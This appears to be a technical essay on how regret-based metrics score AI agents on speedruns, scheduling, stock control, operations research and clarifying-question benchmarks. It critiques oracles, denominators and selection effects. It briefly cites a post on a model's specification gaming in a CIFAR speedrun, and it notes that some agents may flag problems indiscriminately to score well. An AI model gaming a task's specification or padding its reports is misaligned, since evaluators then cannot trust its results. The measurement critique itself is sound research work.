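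Closing half the gap to the best time also doesn't mean doing half the work. By METR's estimates, people had put about $50,000 of labour into the speedrun when the time reached roughly three minutes, and about $250,000 by April 2026. The first fifth of that labour produced about 96% of the time savings, partly because early contributors could borrow ideas that others had already worked out. An agent that started from the 45-minute version and got to three minutes would score 0.96 and still have most of the work ahead of it. Converting progress into human labour cost avoids this problem, but the result is only as accurate as the cost estimate.

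### How the budget changes the score

RE-Bench also showed early on that how agents compare with people depends on how long both are given to work. With two hours per problem, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

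Pass/fail scores also depend on how many attempts or tokens an agent is allowed. METR cites AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming system that solved almost no problems on its first attempt, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. It also cites a test in which agents did so well without a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) that the testers could not calculate a time horizon.

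The newer models' results on another track of the speedrun depend on the budget in the same way. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs with 18 models, on a version that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents had no internet access. They started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim stood at 2,600, so their score was

share of the gap closed = (3,290 − steps) / 690

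| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Best result | Agent time in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 40.6% | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.5% | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.5% | 45.8% | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.9% | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 27.5% | 33.6% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.1% | 8.1% | 1.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was ahead of Kimi K3 after a day but 12 points behind by the end. Fable 5 worked for almost eight times as long as GPT-5.5, so the column of best results doesn't compare the models at equal resources. Prime Intellect also compared the models at equal numbers of hours, experiments and output tokens, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 led each time.

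Even the 24-hour column may be unfair to some models. As METR points out, someone who expects to work for a week will approach a task differently from someone who has a day. Prime Intellect told its agents never to stop, so a model that spent its first day building tools for later experiments would look worse after 24 hours than if it had known it had only a day.

Chance also affects the results. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising, so these are best results, not averages. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times and reach an average loss slightly below the official target, a margin that luck alone would meet about once in a thousand tries. The estimate of random noise that the agents received was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, they measured the noise themselves, and those runs were concentrated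 near the top of the results.

The choice of starting point affects weak agents' scores most. The contest's leaderboard accepted the original recipe at 3,250 steps, but the recipe needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter check. With 3,250 as the starting point, GPT-5.5 closes 2.5% of the gap instead of 8.1%, while Fable 5's share falls only from 81.7% to 80.6%.

Fable 5 also led in a similar contest to train an image classifier. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, which measured each solution over 200 runs, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained most of their speed by shortening an overlong training schedule, while Fable added new changes.

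None of Prime Intellect's runs on the NanoGPT speedrun produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones. The speedrun rewards a long series of small, carefully tested improvements, so Fable 5's 82% is weak evidence of how it would do on a problem that needs one good new idea.

### Turning a continuous result into hours saved

Researchers mostly work alongside an agent, and neither the human curve nor the agent curve shows what they achieve together. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured this joint work. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model.

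People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This measure is like cost at a fixed score, but in hours instead of dollars. It is easier to interpret than a difference in the script's running time. Everyone did the same task, so participants with the better model could not switch to work that suited it. But the pilot only compared the two models, and did not measure how much faster either one makes people than working without AI.

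The speed-up of 1.8 also applies to only one target on one task. If Fable 5 speeds up every stage equally, a 40-hour project would take about 22 hours. If it mainly saves 3.6 hours at the beginning, when people are getting to know the code and making the obvious changes, the same project would take more than 36 hours, a speed-up of only 1.1.

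## Scheduling and inventory tasks: regret against a computed best policy

Nobody knows the fastest possible time for the NanoGPT speedrun, so METR had to use people as the reference. In scheduling and stock control, a computer can often calculate the best possible plan, and testers can measure an agent's regret against that plan, called an oracle. The measured regret depends heavily on what information went into the calculation, because a sensible agent will look wasteful if the oracle was calculated using facts the agent never had.

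### CalBench: completed meetings that cost too much

*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives each of five agents a private calendar with 16 time slots, many already taken by errands. Five meetings then arrive one after another. Each involves three of the agents, who exchange messages and have to enter the meeting in the same slot. They often have to move an errand to make room. In half of the 90 tasks, moving any errand carries a penalty of 1, while in the other half the penalty is much larger for some errands than for others.

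A solver that sees all five calendars calculates the cheapest schedule. For each seat, meaning one agent's place in one game,

excess cost = max(0, the agent's cost − the agent's cost in the cheapest schedule)

This is regret with negative values set to zero. Agents completed all their meetings in 358 of 630 seats (57%), and 26.3% of those 358 still cost more than the optimum.

| Model | Seats with every meeting completed | Share of these with excess cost | Mean excess cost per meeting |
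|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 11.5% | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62 | 19.4% | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 61 | 23.0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52 | 26.9% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 28.0% | 0.85 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43 | 41.9% | 1.62 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 38 | 42.1% | 6.00 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least likely to have any excess, but its mean excess is more than twice Gemini 3 Flash's. Only six of its seats had any excess, averaging about 6.6 per meeting, compared with 1.2 for Gemini's fourteen. The agents saw errand costs of 1, 10 and 100, and the averages are large enough that excess was probably measured on that scale. If so, needlessly moving one important errand adds more excess than needlessly moving dozens of trivial ones.

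GPT-5.4 Mini accounts for just over half of the total excess. This is probably partly because it mentioned its own costs or constraints far less often than the other models (6.3% against 29.2%), and the other agents can't avoid a high-cost slot if they don't know about the cost.

Some of the 26.3% may not be waste. If two schedules are equally good for the group, the solver picks one. If the agents settle on the other, one of them moves an errand that the solver's schedule left in place, and that agent's seat shows an excess even though the group lost nothing.

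Zou and colleagues rate a task's difficulty by the share of possible schedules that work. There are 524,160 ways to put five meetings into 16 slots, and the fewer of these that fit everyone's calendar, the harder the task. Because the scale measures only how hard it is to fit the meetings in at all, an easy task could still leave plenty of room for regret.

### Measuring regret only among successes

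An agent that fails to arrange a meeting moves no errands, so the failure adds nothing to its cost. The solver's cost also covers only the meetings that took place. An agent can therefore lower its excess cost by giving up on difficult meetings.

Suppose agents A and B play ten games, five easy ones with plenty of free slots and five with crowded calendars. A completes only the easy games, with a regret of 0 in each. B does the same and also completes the crowded games, with a regret of 2 in each. Averaged over completed games, A's regret is 0 and B's is 1, so B looks worse even though it matched A on the easy games and completed the crowded ones too. Comparing the agents only on games both completed gives a tie, which doesn't penalize B but ignores the five extra games it completed.

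Something like this may have happened in the games with unequal errand costs. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest excess cost of the seven models but scheduled only 77% of its meetings. DeepSeek V4 Pro scheduled 84% and had a somewhat higher excess cost. The figures don't show whether Llama chose better slots or left the awkward meetings unscheduled.

Zou and colleagues therefore also calculate a cost that includes a charge for missed meetings:

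adjusted cost per meeting = [excess cost + missed meetings × (worst − best)] / number of meetings

Here "best" and "worst" are the agent's costs in the least and most disruptive schedules that include every meeting. The paper describes the penalty as conservative, and it is severe. An agent that misses one of its three meetings and schedules the other two perfectly gets the same score as an agent that schedules all three in the most disruptive way possible. But an agent whose costs are equal in both schedules receives no penalty for missing a meeting. A rough penalty still seems better than none, although the harm from missing a meeting depends on its purpose, which no solver can work out from the calendars.

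### Why a hindsight oracle charges for bad luck

The CalBench solver works from every calendar and all five meetings at once, while each agent has one calendar and receives the meetings one at a time. Zou and colleagues also tested a simple program in which the participants send a full list of their costs to one participant, who picks the lowest-cost slot. It arranged every meeting and still had an average excess of 0.26 in the games with equal errand costs, where the language models ranged from 0.18 to 0.44. The program has no information about later meetings and never moves earlier ones. Much of the models' apparent poor judgement could therefore be due to limited information.

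A hindsight oracle is a reference policy that chooses after seeing how everything turned out. A fair oracle is the best policy that uses only the information the agent had. Suppose a shop can order 10 or 30 units of a product that costs $2 and sells for $8, and unsold units are worthless. Demand is equally likely to be 10 or 30.

| | Profit if demand is 10 | Profit if demand is 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
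| Order 10 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Order 30 | $20 | $180 | $100 |
| Hindsight oracle | $60 | $180 | $120 |

The fair oracle orders 30, because that earns more on average. An agent that also orders 30 has no regret against it. The same agent has a regret of $40 against the hindsight oracle whenever demand is low, or $20 on average, although it made the best decision available. An agent that orders 10 has an average regret of $40 against the fair oracle and $60 against the hindsight oracle.

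The hindsight oracle can never do worse on average than the fair one:

E[max over a of V(a, x)] ≥ max over a of E[V(a, x)]

V(a, x) is the value of action a when the unknown quantity turns out to be x, and E is the average over x. For each x, the best action for that x is worth at least as much as any action fixed in advance, so choosing the best action for each x is also worth at least as much on average. The difference between the two sides, $20 here, is called the expected value of perfect information. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) notes that this is also the most a decision maker would pay to learn x beforehand.

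Because all agents share the same reference, switching between these oracles doesn't change the agents' ranking by mean regret, but it does change how much room for improvement they appear to have.

InventoryBench is a set of 1,320 simulated stock-control problems, on which a score of 1 means serving all demand immediately with nothing left over. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SabreAgent* that a hindsight oracle would score 0.866, because deliveries take time and some orders never arrive. The best of ten published methods, nine of which consult a language model every week, scores 0.538, a regret of 0.328. SabreAgent, a forecasting and optimisation program that makes no language-model calls while it runs, scores 0.631 without seeing the future, so roughly 28% of that regret was avoidable. Nobody knows how much of the rest is due to bad luck and how much could be removed by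 better methods.

A reference chosen with hindsight can still be beaten. Liu and colleagues also picked the best constant stock level for each problem after the fact, and it scored 0.589, more than all ten published methods but less than SabreAgent. The choice used full knowledge of the future, but the level had to stay the same throughout each problem, like the reference in Recht's guessing game that was limited to one colour for every round.

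A hindsight oracle that treats demand as given may not be optimal when demand depends on earlier decisions, as it does if customers who find empty shelves stop coming back. *gym-invmgmt* (2026), a framework for comparing stock-control methods, does not count its oracle as a certified optimum in such cases.

### STOCKTAKE's fair oracle

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) presents a stock-control test in which the reference policy gets the same observations as the agent. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Demand, the supplier, freight prices, the port, product quality and the Suez Canal each switch between normal and troubled conditions. The agent sees only signs of these conditions, such as the number of days ships wait for a berth, and most of the signs are noisy. Sea freight costs about $4 per unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and arrives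 the next week. Each unit of missed demand costs $20, so recognising trouble early saves money.

Each week, the oracle uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each of the six hidden conditions. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and chooses the action with the lowest average cost from a short list. This is feasible because the conditions change independently of one another and of the agent's orders, so the oracle can track each one separately.

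At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that orders up to a fixed stock level every week and ignores all warning signs. An agent's score is

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of oracle)

In one scenario, costs were $9,101 under the simple rule, $6,932 under the oracle and $8,539 under Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet saved $562 compared with the simple rule, out of a possible $2,169, which gives a skill of 0.26. Its regret against the oracle was $1,607. Dividing that by the possible saving gives a normalised regret of 0.74, which is 1 minus the skill.

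Each model played 50 scenarios once. The skill columns leave out one scenario in which the simple rule was cheaper than the oracle.

| Model | Mean skill | Median skill | Scenarios cheaper than the simple rule | Hidden problems the model named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 | 88% |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 | 87% |
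| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 | 84% |

Grok and DeepSeek did worse on average than a rule that ignores every warning sign. Similarly, *AutoVend* (2026) reports that four of five language-model agents managing vending machines did worse than a rule-based stock policy over 180 simulated days.

The order of the bottom two depends on the measure. DeepSeek leads Grok 28 to 21 if beating the simple rule counts as a pass, but it trails on mean skill because its bad runs were worse. The mean is a little fragile because the oracle saved less than $700 in three scenarios, where a modest overspend gives a very low score.

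### Errors of judgement and errors of action

An agent can lose money because it misreads the situation, or because it reads the situation correctly but orders the wrong amount. Regret against a hindsight oracle also includes losses due to facts that nobody could have known. Using the fair oracle removes those losses but doesn't by itself separate the other two kinds. To separate them, Deb and Krishnan required each agent to explain its decision every week, and a language model recorded which problems the agent named.

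The four models named between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week they began, yet their skill ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models failed mostly in how they acted. In one scenario, Sonnet correctly identified congestion at the port but later stopped ordering by sea, even though its warehouse was empty, because it was relying on 104 units stuck behind the congestion. DeepSeek recognised a two-week closure of the canal but overreacted. It paid for air freight and placed orders for 80 units when it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week. That run had a skill of −1.45.

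The evidence that models overreact or underreact is good, but the detection rates separate errors of judgement from errors of action less clearly than they seem to. The grader checked only whether a model named a problem, so a model could get full credit while badly misjudging how long the problem would last. Sonnet's mistake at the port looks to me like a misjudgement of when the stock would arrive. False alarms also don't count against the detection rate, so an agent that named all six problems every week would detect 100% of them with no delay. DeepSeek and Grok were the quickest to name problems and also had the lowest skill, and they may have been quick because they tended to report problems whether or not they existed.

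Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, show how to make the separation exact when an agent's beliefs are known:

regret against an oracle that knows the true state = belief–action gap + value of perfect information

The belief–action gap is the value an agent loses by not taking the best action given its own beliefs. In the shop example, the agent that orders 10 has a regret of $60, of which $40 is this gap and $20 is the value of perfect information. Okcu and colleagues applied the formula to 3,194 decisions by a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, in a grid maze. When the model reasoned before acting, the belief–action gap fell from 0.47 to 0.27, but the rest of the regret rose from 0.21 to 0.31, so mean regret fell only from 0.68 to 0.58. These figures are less convincing than the formula, because the researchers had to estimate the model's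 beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices, and the estimated preferences predicted only 45% of its actions in new cases.

### What STOCKTAKE's oracle still knows

The oracle has one remaining advantage, which Deb and Krishnan disclose. It uses the simulation's true probabilities, while the models get only a description in words. For example, the oracle has the exact figures for sales promotions, which begin in 3% of normal weeks, last four weeks and raise average demand from 20 units to 26. The models' instructions refer only to "short promo spikes". Some of the models' regret is therefore due to not having these figures, and rerunning the test with the figures in the instructions would show how much.

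The oracle is also limited to three order sizes: nothing, four weeks of demand or six. Agents beat it in 33 of 196 scored runs, partly through luck, so a skill of 1 is a demanding standard but not the maximum.

The ranking also depends on the costs set in the simulation. DeepSeek and Grok spent too much on avoiding shortages when a missed sale cost $20. At $60, the same spending might have been worthwhile, so a company would need to enter its own costs before using the ranking.

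### ORAgentBench: feasibility, quality and pass rate on the same runs

Operations research is the use of mathematics to plan things like delivery routes, staff rosters and production. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *ORAgentBench*, collected 107 such tasks. The agent gets a description and data files, and has 45 minutes to write a program that produces a plan. A hidden checker first tests whether the plan is feasible, meaning that it obeys every hard rule. For most tasks where the aim is to minimise cost, it then calculates

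quality = ½ × [1 + (reference cost − agent's cost) / (reference cost − lower bound)]

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The reference is a good solution that the designers have checked, and the lower bound is a cost that no feasible plan can beat. Matching the reference gives 0.5. A plan passes if it is feasible and its quality is above 0.4.

The feasibility test has to come before the regret calculation, because breaking rules often saves money. A delivery plan that skips a customer can cost less than the best legitimate plan, which would give it negative regret. Missed meetings in CalBench cause the same problem.

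The scale depends on how close the lower bound is to the reference. If the reference costs $10,000 and the bound is $9,000, a plan passes if it costs less than $10,200. If the bound is $9,900, the plan must cost less than $10,020. A tighter lower bound makes the pass mark stricter, even if the extra $180 matters equally to the customer in both cases.

The table combines the results for easy, medium and hard tasks. The last column is approximate and treats infeasible plans as having zero quality.

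| Model | Feasible | Mean quality, all tasks | Pass rate | Mean quality, feasible plans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 0.32 | 35.5% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 0.31 | 34.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51% | 0.29 | 32.7% | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43% | 0.22 | 27.1% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39% | 0.24 | 26.2% | 0.62 |

The selection effect appears again in the last column, where DeepSeek V4 Flash seems better than GPT-5.4 although it produced 19 fewer feasible plans and passed ten fewer tasks. Kimi K2.6 passed one more task than DeepSeek V4 Flash but had lower mean quality. With one attempt per task, a one-task difference could easily be chance.

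More than a third of GPT-5.4's feasible plans failed on quality. Some of them might still improve on a company's current plan if that plan is worse than the reference, but the pass rate counts them all as failures. For such a company, mean regret in dollars against its current plan would be more useful than any of the four columns.

Operations research tasks also suit repeated attempts, because a program can check several plans against the rules and compare their costs. Over three runs on the hard tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro had an average pass rate of 13.7%. It passed 32.4% of the tasks at least once and 2.9% all three times.

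### When low regret hides failure

Regret measures how much worse an agent's choice was than the best available option, so it can be low even when every option is bad. Suppose an agent has two ways to repair a failed job. If they succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, choosing the worse one gives a regret of 0.1. If they succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1, choosing the worse one also gives a regret of 0.1, but the agent succeeds 10% of the time instead of 80%.

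Dividing regret by the best available probability of success helps a little, since it gives 11% in the first situation and 50% in the second. But an agent that always chooses the better repair has zero regret in both situations, with or without this division, even though it fails four times out of five in the second.

In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about tests of how agents recover from failures. Some of these tests try several recovery actions from the same saved point and record which one wins. Xu and colleagues show that if two equally costly actions have success probabilities p and q, the record of winners and ties has exactly the same distribution as it would with 1 − q and 1 − p. So success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 are indistinguishable from 0.2 and 0.1, however many trials there are. The proof swaps the two actions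 and also swaps successes with failures. This leaves the difference between the actions' running totals unchanged, and the winner depends only on that difference.

They then tested three GPT-5.6 models on 12 failed tasks, with three recovery actions and eight attempts at each, for a total of 864 runs. With one attempt per action, separate sets of runs with the model Luna agreed on the best action or actions 85.4% of the time, but the chosen actions succeeded in only 1.4% of new attempts. Every case of agreement was a tie in which all the actions had failed, which shows that a result can look stable just because every action fails. The success rate is weak evidence of Luna's ability to repair things, because more than half of the 864 runs failed when the model did not follow the test's protocol.

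Xu and colleagues recommend reporting four quantities:

- Agreement is how often separate sets of runs select the same best action or actions.
- The all-zero fraction is the share of comparisons that match only because every action failed in both sets.
- Held-out success is the success rate of the selected action in runs that played no part in selecting it.
- Pooled success is the average success rate across all the actions.

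The pooled success rate distinguishes the two pairs. If the gap between the actions is 0.1, a pooled rate of 0.85 means that they succeed with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and a pooled rate of 0.15 means 0.2 and 0.1. Regret likewise needs to be reported with a second measure, such as the success rate or the average value the agent obtained.

Recovery tests are especially prone to this problem because they start after something has gone wrong. If the agent caused the failure, measuring regret from that point leaves out the mistake that caused it. In other cases the agent isn't at fault. For example, in the simulated InventoryBench problems where about a third of orders never arrive, even the hindsight oracle scores 0.68. An agent that matched that score would have no regret, even though the shop would still need a more reliable supplier.

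## RegretBench: regret in deciding when to ask the user a question

The shop in the ordering example had to guess the demand, but an assistant that works for a person can often ask for the information it lacks. Asking is worthwhile if the answer improves the result enough to outweigh the interruption. An assistant can make the mistake of guessing what the user meant, or of asking questions that don't help. RegretBench, which Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, measures both mistakes on one scale.

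### From an ambiguous request to a score

Each task starts with an ambiguous request, such as "Who are the main actors in the film Red Dust?" Several films have that title. The software picks one of the possible meanings at random as the user's hidden intent. The model receives only the request and can either answer immediately or first ask up to five questions in its own words.

A program matches each question to a short list of meaningful ones. For Red Dust, the list might include a question about the film's year, because the answer would narrow down the candidates. If a question matches nothing on the list, the program penalizes it as unsupported. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, plays the user and replies according to the hidden intent.

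The conversation ends when the model gives its answer, and the model then receives

reward = U − λ × N − P

where U is 1 if the answer fits the hidden intent and 0 otherwise, N is the number of tokens the model wrote, λ is the price per token, and P is the sum of the penalties. Besides unsupported questions, the penalties cover needless questions after the intent is clear, failure to answer before the limit, and even vague or contradictory replies from the user.

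Ta and colleagues measure regret against a reference planner, which chooses from the list of meaningful questions. They divide it by the planner's advantage over the best policy that answers at once:

normalised regret = (planner's reward − model's reward) / max(planner's reward − reward for answering at once, ε)

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, so that answering at once earns 0.50 on average, and the planner earns 0.99 by asking one question that carries a small penalty. A model that also earns 0.99 has a normalised regret of 0. A model that earns 0.50 has a normalised regret of 1, so its questions gained it nothing overall. A model that earns 0.20 has a normalised regret of 1.6 and would have done better to answer at once.

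### Similar success, different regret

The table shows the results on question-answering requests with a cooperative simulated user. The "sum" column adds reward and regret.

| Model | Success | Token cost | Reward | Regret | Sum | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 0.140 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.998 | 0.563 |
| GPT 4.1 | 79.3% | 0.113 | 0.658 | 0.337 | 0.996 | 0.582 |
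| DeepSeek V4 Flash, no reasoning | 75.4% | 0.103 | 0.624 | 0.372 | 0.996 | 0.644 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73.2% | 0.099 | 0.609 | 0.386 | 0.995 | 0.672 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 79.6% | 0.131 | 0.595 | 0.403 | 0.998 | 0.696 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 79.9% | 0.178 | 0.567 | 0.429 | 0.996 | 0.729 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 71.1% | 0.114 | 0.566 | 0.430 | 0.996 | 0.746 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.5% | 0.139 | 0.565 | 0.431 | 0.996 | 0.745 |
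| GPT 5 Mini | 77.4% | 0.184 | 0.550 | 0.446 | 0.995 | 0.767 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.0% | 0.169 | 0.486 | 0.511 | 0.996 | 0.863 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 71.7% | 0.157 | 0.484 | 0.511 | 0.995 | 0.886 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, no reasoning | 63.9% | 0.126 | 0.466 | 0.530 | 0.995 | 0.924 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 70.7% | 0.194 | 0.461 | 0.535 | 0.996 | 0.928 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 0.219 | 0.439 | 0.557 | 0.995 | 0.972 |
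| K2-V2 | 39.1% | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.623 | 0.897 | 1.016 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.584 | −4.236 | 5.231 | 0.996 | 8.752 |

Llama 4 Scout and GPT 4.1 found the right intent almost equally often, but Scout's regret was 0.557 and GPT 4.1's was 0.337. Scout asked 2.1 questions per conversation, while GPT 4.1 asked 1.2. Token use added 0.106 more to Scout's regret than to GPT 4.1's, and penalties added 0.116 more, which together account for the whole difference.

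K2-Think V2 succeeds 74% of the time, yet its regret is 5.23. It asked 3.4 times as many questions as GPT 4.1, but its token cost was 40 times as high. The token cost has no cap, so a wordy model that is usually right can score far worse than one that gives a short wrong answer. Some of the text may be reasoning the user never reads, and a user who gets the right answer without a long wait might not mind it.

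### Why regret mostly restates the reward

Each sum of reward and raw regret in the table should equal the planner's reward, which is the same for every model. The sum is between 0.995 and 0.998 in 15 of the 16 rows, so raw regret is roughly 0.996 minus the reward, and ranking the models by either one gives almost the same order.

K2-V2 is the exception, with a sum of 0.897. Its row contains another mistake, because success minus token cost and penalties is 0.067, not the reported reward of 0.274. The rows for K2-Think V2 and Grok with reasoning are also slightly inconsistent, and the published penalties for GPT 5.4 Nano and Nemotron appear to be ten times too large.

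Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 4.1 are effectively tied for the lowest regret, and a much smaller discrepancy determines which ranks first. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a slightly higher reward than GPT 4.1 but also a slightly higher regret, which couldn't happen if both were measured against exactly the same reference. The sums of reward and regret for the two models differ by 0.002, perhaps because of chance in the simulated conversations.

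Normalising hardly changes the ranking either. It moves Gemini back ahead of GPT 4.1, and Llama 4 Maverick ahead of Qwen 3.5 Flash by 0.0007. Each model's mean regret is between 0.57 and 0.61 times its mean normalised regret, so normalising typically divides regret by about 0.6. That is what one would expect if most requests have two or three possible meanings. A guess is right half the time with two meanings and a third of the time with three, which leaves roughly 0.5 or 0.67 to gain by asking.

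Normalising makes a score of 1 meaningful, because a policy of answering at once should get 1. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.972, so asking questions left it barely better off than answering at once, which isn't obvious from its reward of 0.439. K2-V2 almost never asked anything and scored 1.016, close to the expected 1. In a separate test on product searches, Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.99, Qwen 3.5 Flash 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01. All three asked two or three questions per search, and by this measure none did noticeably better than guessing.

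### When the denominator is small

As with the Atari scores, a few tasks with small denominators can dominate an average of normalised regrets. Suppose nine requests are ambiguous, with 0.5 to gain from asking on each, and an agent loses 0.05 on each, giving a normalised regret of 0.1 per request. The tenth request is almost clear, so asking could gain only 0.01, but the agent asks anyway and loses 0.1, giving a normalised regret of 10.

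In total, the agent lost 0.55 of an available 4.51, or 12%. The average over all ten is nevertheless 1.09, as if the agent had done worse than by never asking. Dividing total regret by total gain seems the better summary here, although it gives more weight to requests with more to gain.

RegretBench largely avoids the problem because it treats all meanings of a request as equally likely. Ta and colleagues also removed requests with one dominant meaning, such as "What is Neymar known for?" As a result, RegretBench hardly tests whether a model can recognise that no question is needed. A model that asked one sensible question every time would do well on it, even though users might find that irritating.

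### Dividing by the spread of the options

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, use a denominator that prevents any one decision from dominating. Their benchmark has 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and decides three times whether to rely on the partner, check its work, help it or do without it. The rules and probabilities are in the instructions, so a computer can calculate the expected cost of every action, assuming the best choices afterwards. Then

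normalised regret = (cost of chosen action − lowest cost) / (highest cost − lowest cost)

This is always between 0 and 1, and the average leaves out decisions where every action costs the same.

The drawback of normalised regret is that small and large mistakes can get the same score. In one scenario the model can delegate a job to its partner or pay 3.5 for a backup that is certain to work. If the partner did well on an earlier job of the same kind, delegating has an expected cost of 3.18, so buying the backup wastes 0.32. If the partner failed the earlier job, delegating has an expected cost of 5.88 and wastes 2.38. The second mistake is more than seven times as large, but both have a normalised regret of 1 because with two options the wrong one is always the worst one.

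Adding a much worse option would also lower the normalised regret of the existing mistakes. If the model could abandon the job at a cost of 12, needlessly buying the backup would have a normalised regret of 0.04 instead of 1, though it would still waste 0.32.

| Model | Accuracy | Normalised regret | Errors | Decisions never reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 0.22% | 10 | 0 |
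| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 3.72% | 66 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 2.96% | 88 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 1.19% | 77 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 6.68% | 144 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 5.19% | 158 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 7.99% | 185 | 0 |

Gemini is more accurate than DeepSeek but has three times its normalised regret. One explanation is that many of DeepSeek's errors were replies that the software couldn't read. Such a reply counts as an error and ends the scenario, but it has no expected cost, so it probably adds nothing to the regret. Each one leaves at most two later decisions unreached, so at least 41 of DeepSeek's 77 errors must have been unreadable replies. DeepSeek therefore made at most 36 wrong choices, against Gemini's 66. DeepSeek's wrong choices may also have been milder.

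Many of the wrong choices resemble needless questions to a user. In 32 scenarios, the fee for testing the partner exceeded the test's expected benefit, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. In one of these scenarios, six of the seven models bought a test that reduced later losses by only 0.046, for a fee of 0.30. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 needless tests had no expected benefit even before subtracting the fee.

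### Dividing by the optimum, or using probabilities

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks in which a simulated colleague knows facts that are missing from the records. The loss is the plan's excess cost divided by the lowest possible cost, capped at 1. A plan that can't be carried out also has a loss of 1. This measure is easy to understand, but large unavoidable costs make waste look small. If the best plan costs $1,000, including $900 in unavoidable rent, an agent that wastes $50 has a loss of only 0.05, even though it spent 50% more than necessary on the costs it could control.

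A 2024 proposal from robotics gives up on dividing altogether. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, wanted to find the moments when a simulated self-driving car's wrong predictions about other drivers led it to act badly. In one scene the car expected a stopped truck to move, changed lanes and crashed. In another it swerved sharply at an intersection to avoid nearby traffic. The regrets in reward were 11.4 and 11.7, so the crash looked slightly less serious. Nakamura and colleagues therefore converted rewards R into probabilities:

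P(a) = exp(R(a)) / sum of exp(R(a′)) over all candidate actions a′

regret = P(best action) − P(chosen action)

This gives 0.56 for the crash and 0.34 for the swerve, which is the intuitive order, but the formula may produce it for the wrong reason. With a reward gap of 11.4, the chosen action is about 90,000 times less likely than the best one, so its probability is practically zero in both scenes. The regret is then just the probability of the best action, which depends on how many other good actions there were. For the same crash, the regret is close to 1 if the car had only one way to avoid it, but falls to 0.5 if it had two equally good ways.

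The conversion also made little practical difference, since 19 of the 20 worst scenes were the same in both versions. Retraining the prediction model on the 20 scenes with the highest regret reduced collision costs by 65% in difficult scenes it had not seen, compared with 33% for 20 random scenes. The test included only three of these difficult scenes, so this is modest evidence that regret identifies the failures that matter. However, average regret after retraining was 0.016 in both cases, so it did not reflect the difference in collision costs.

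### The price of a question

Ta and colleagues chose the token price and the penalties in RegretBench, but their paper doesn't give the amounts. GPT 4.1's average conversation costs 0.113 in tokens, about a ninth of the value of a right answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro ties with GPT 4.1 only at the chosen token price. If the models' behavior didn't change, Gemini would lead by 0.013 at half the price, and GPT 4.1 would lead by 0.026 at double that price.

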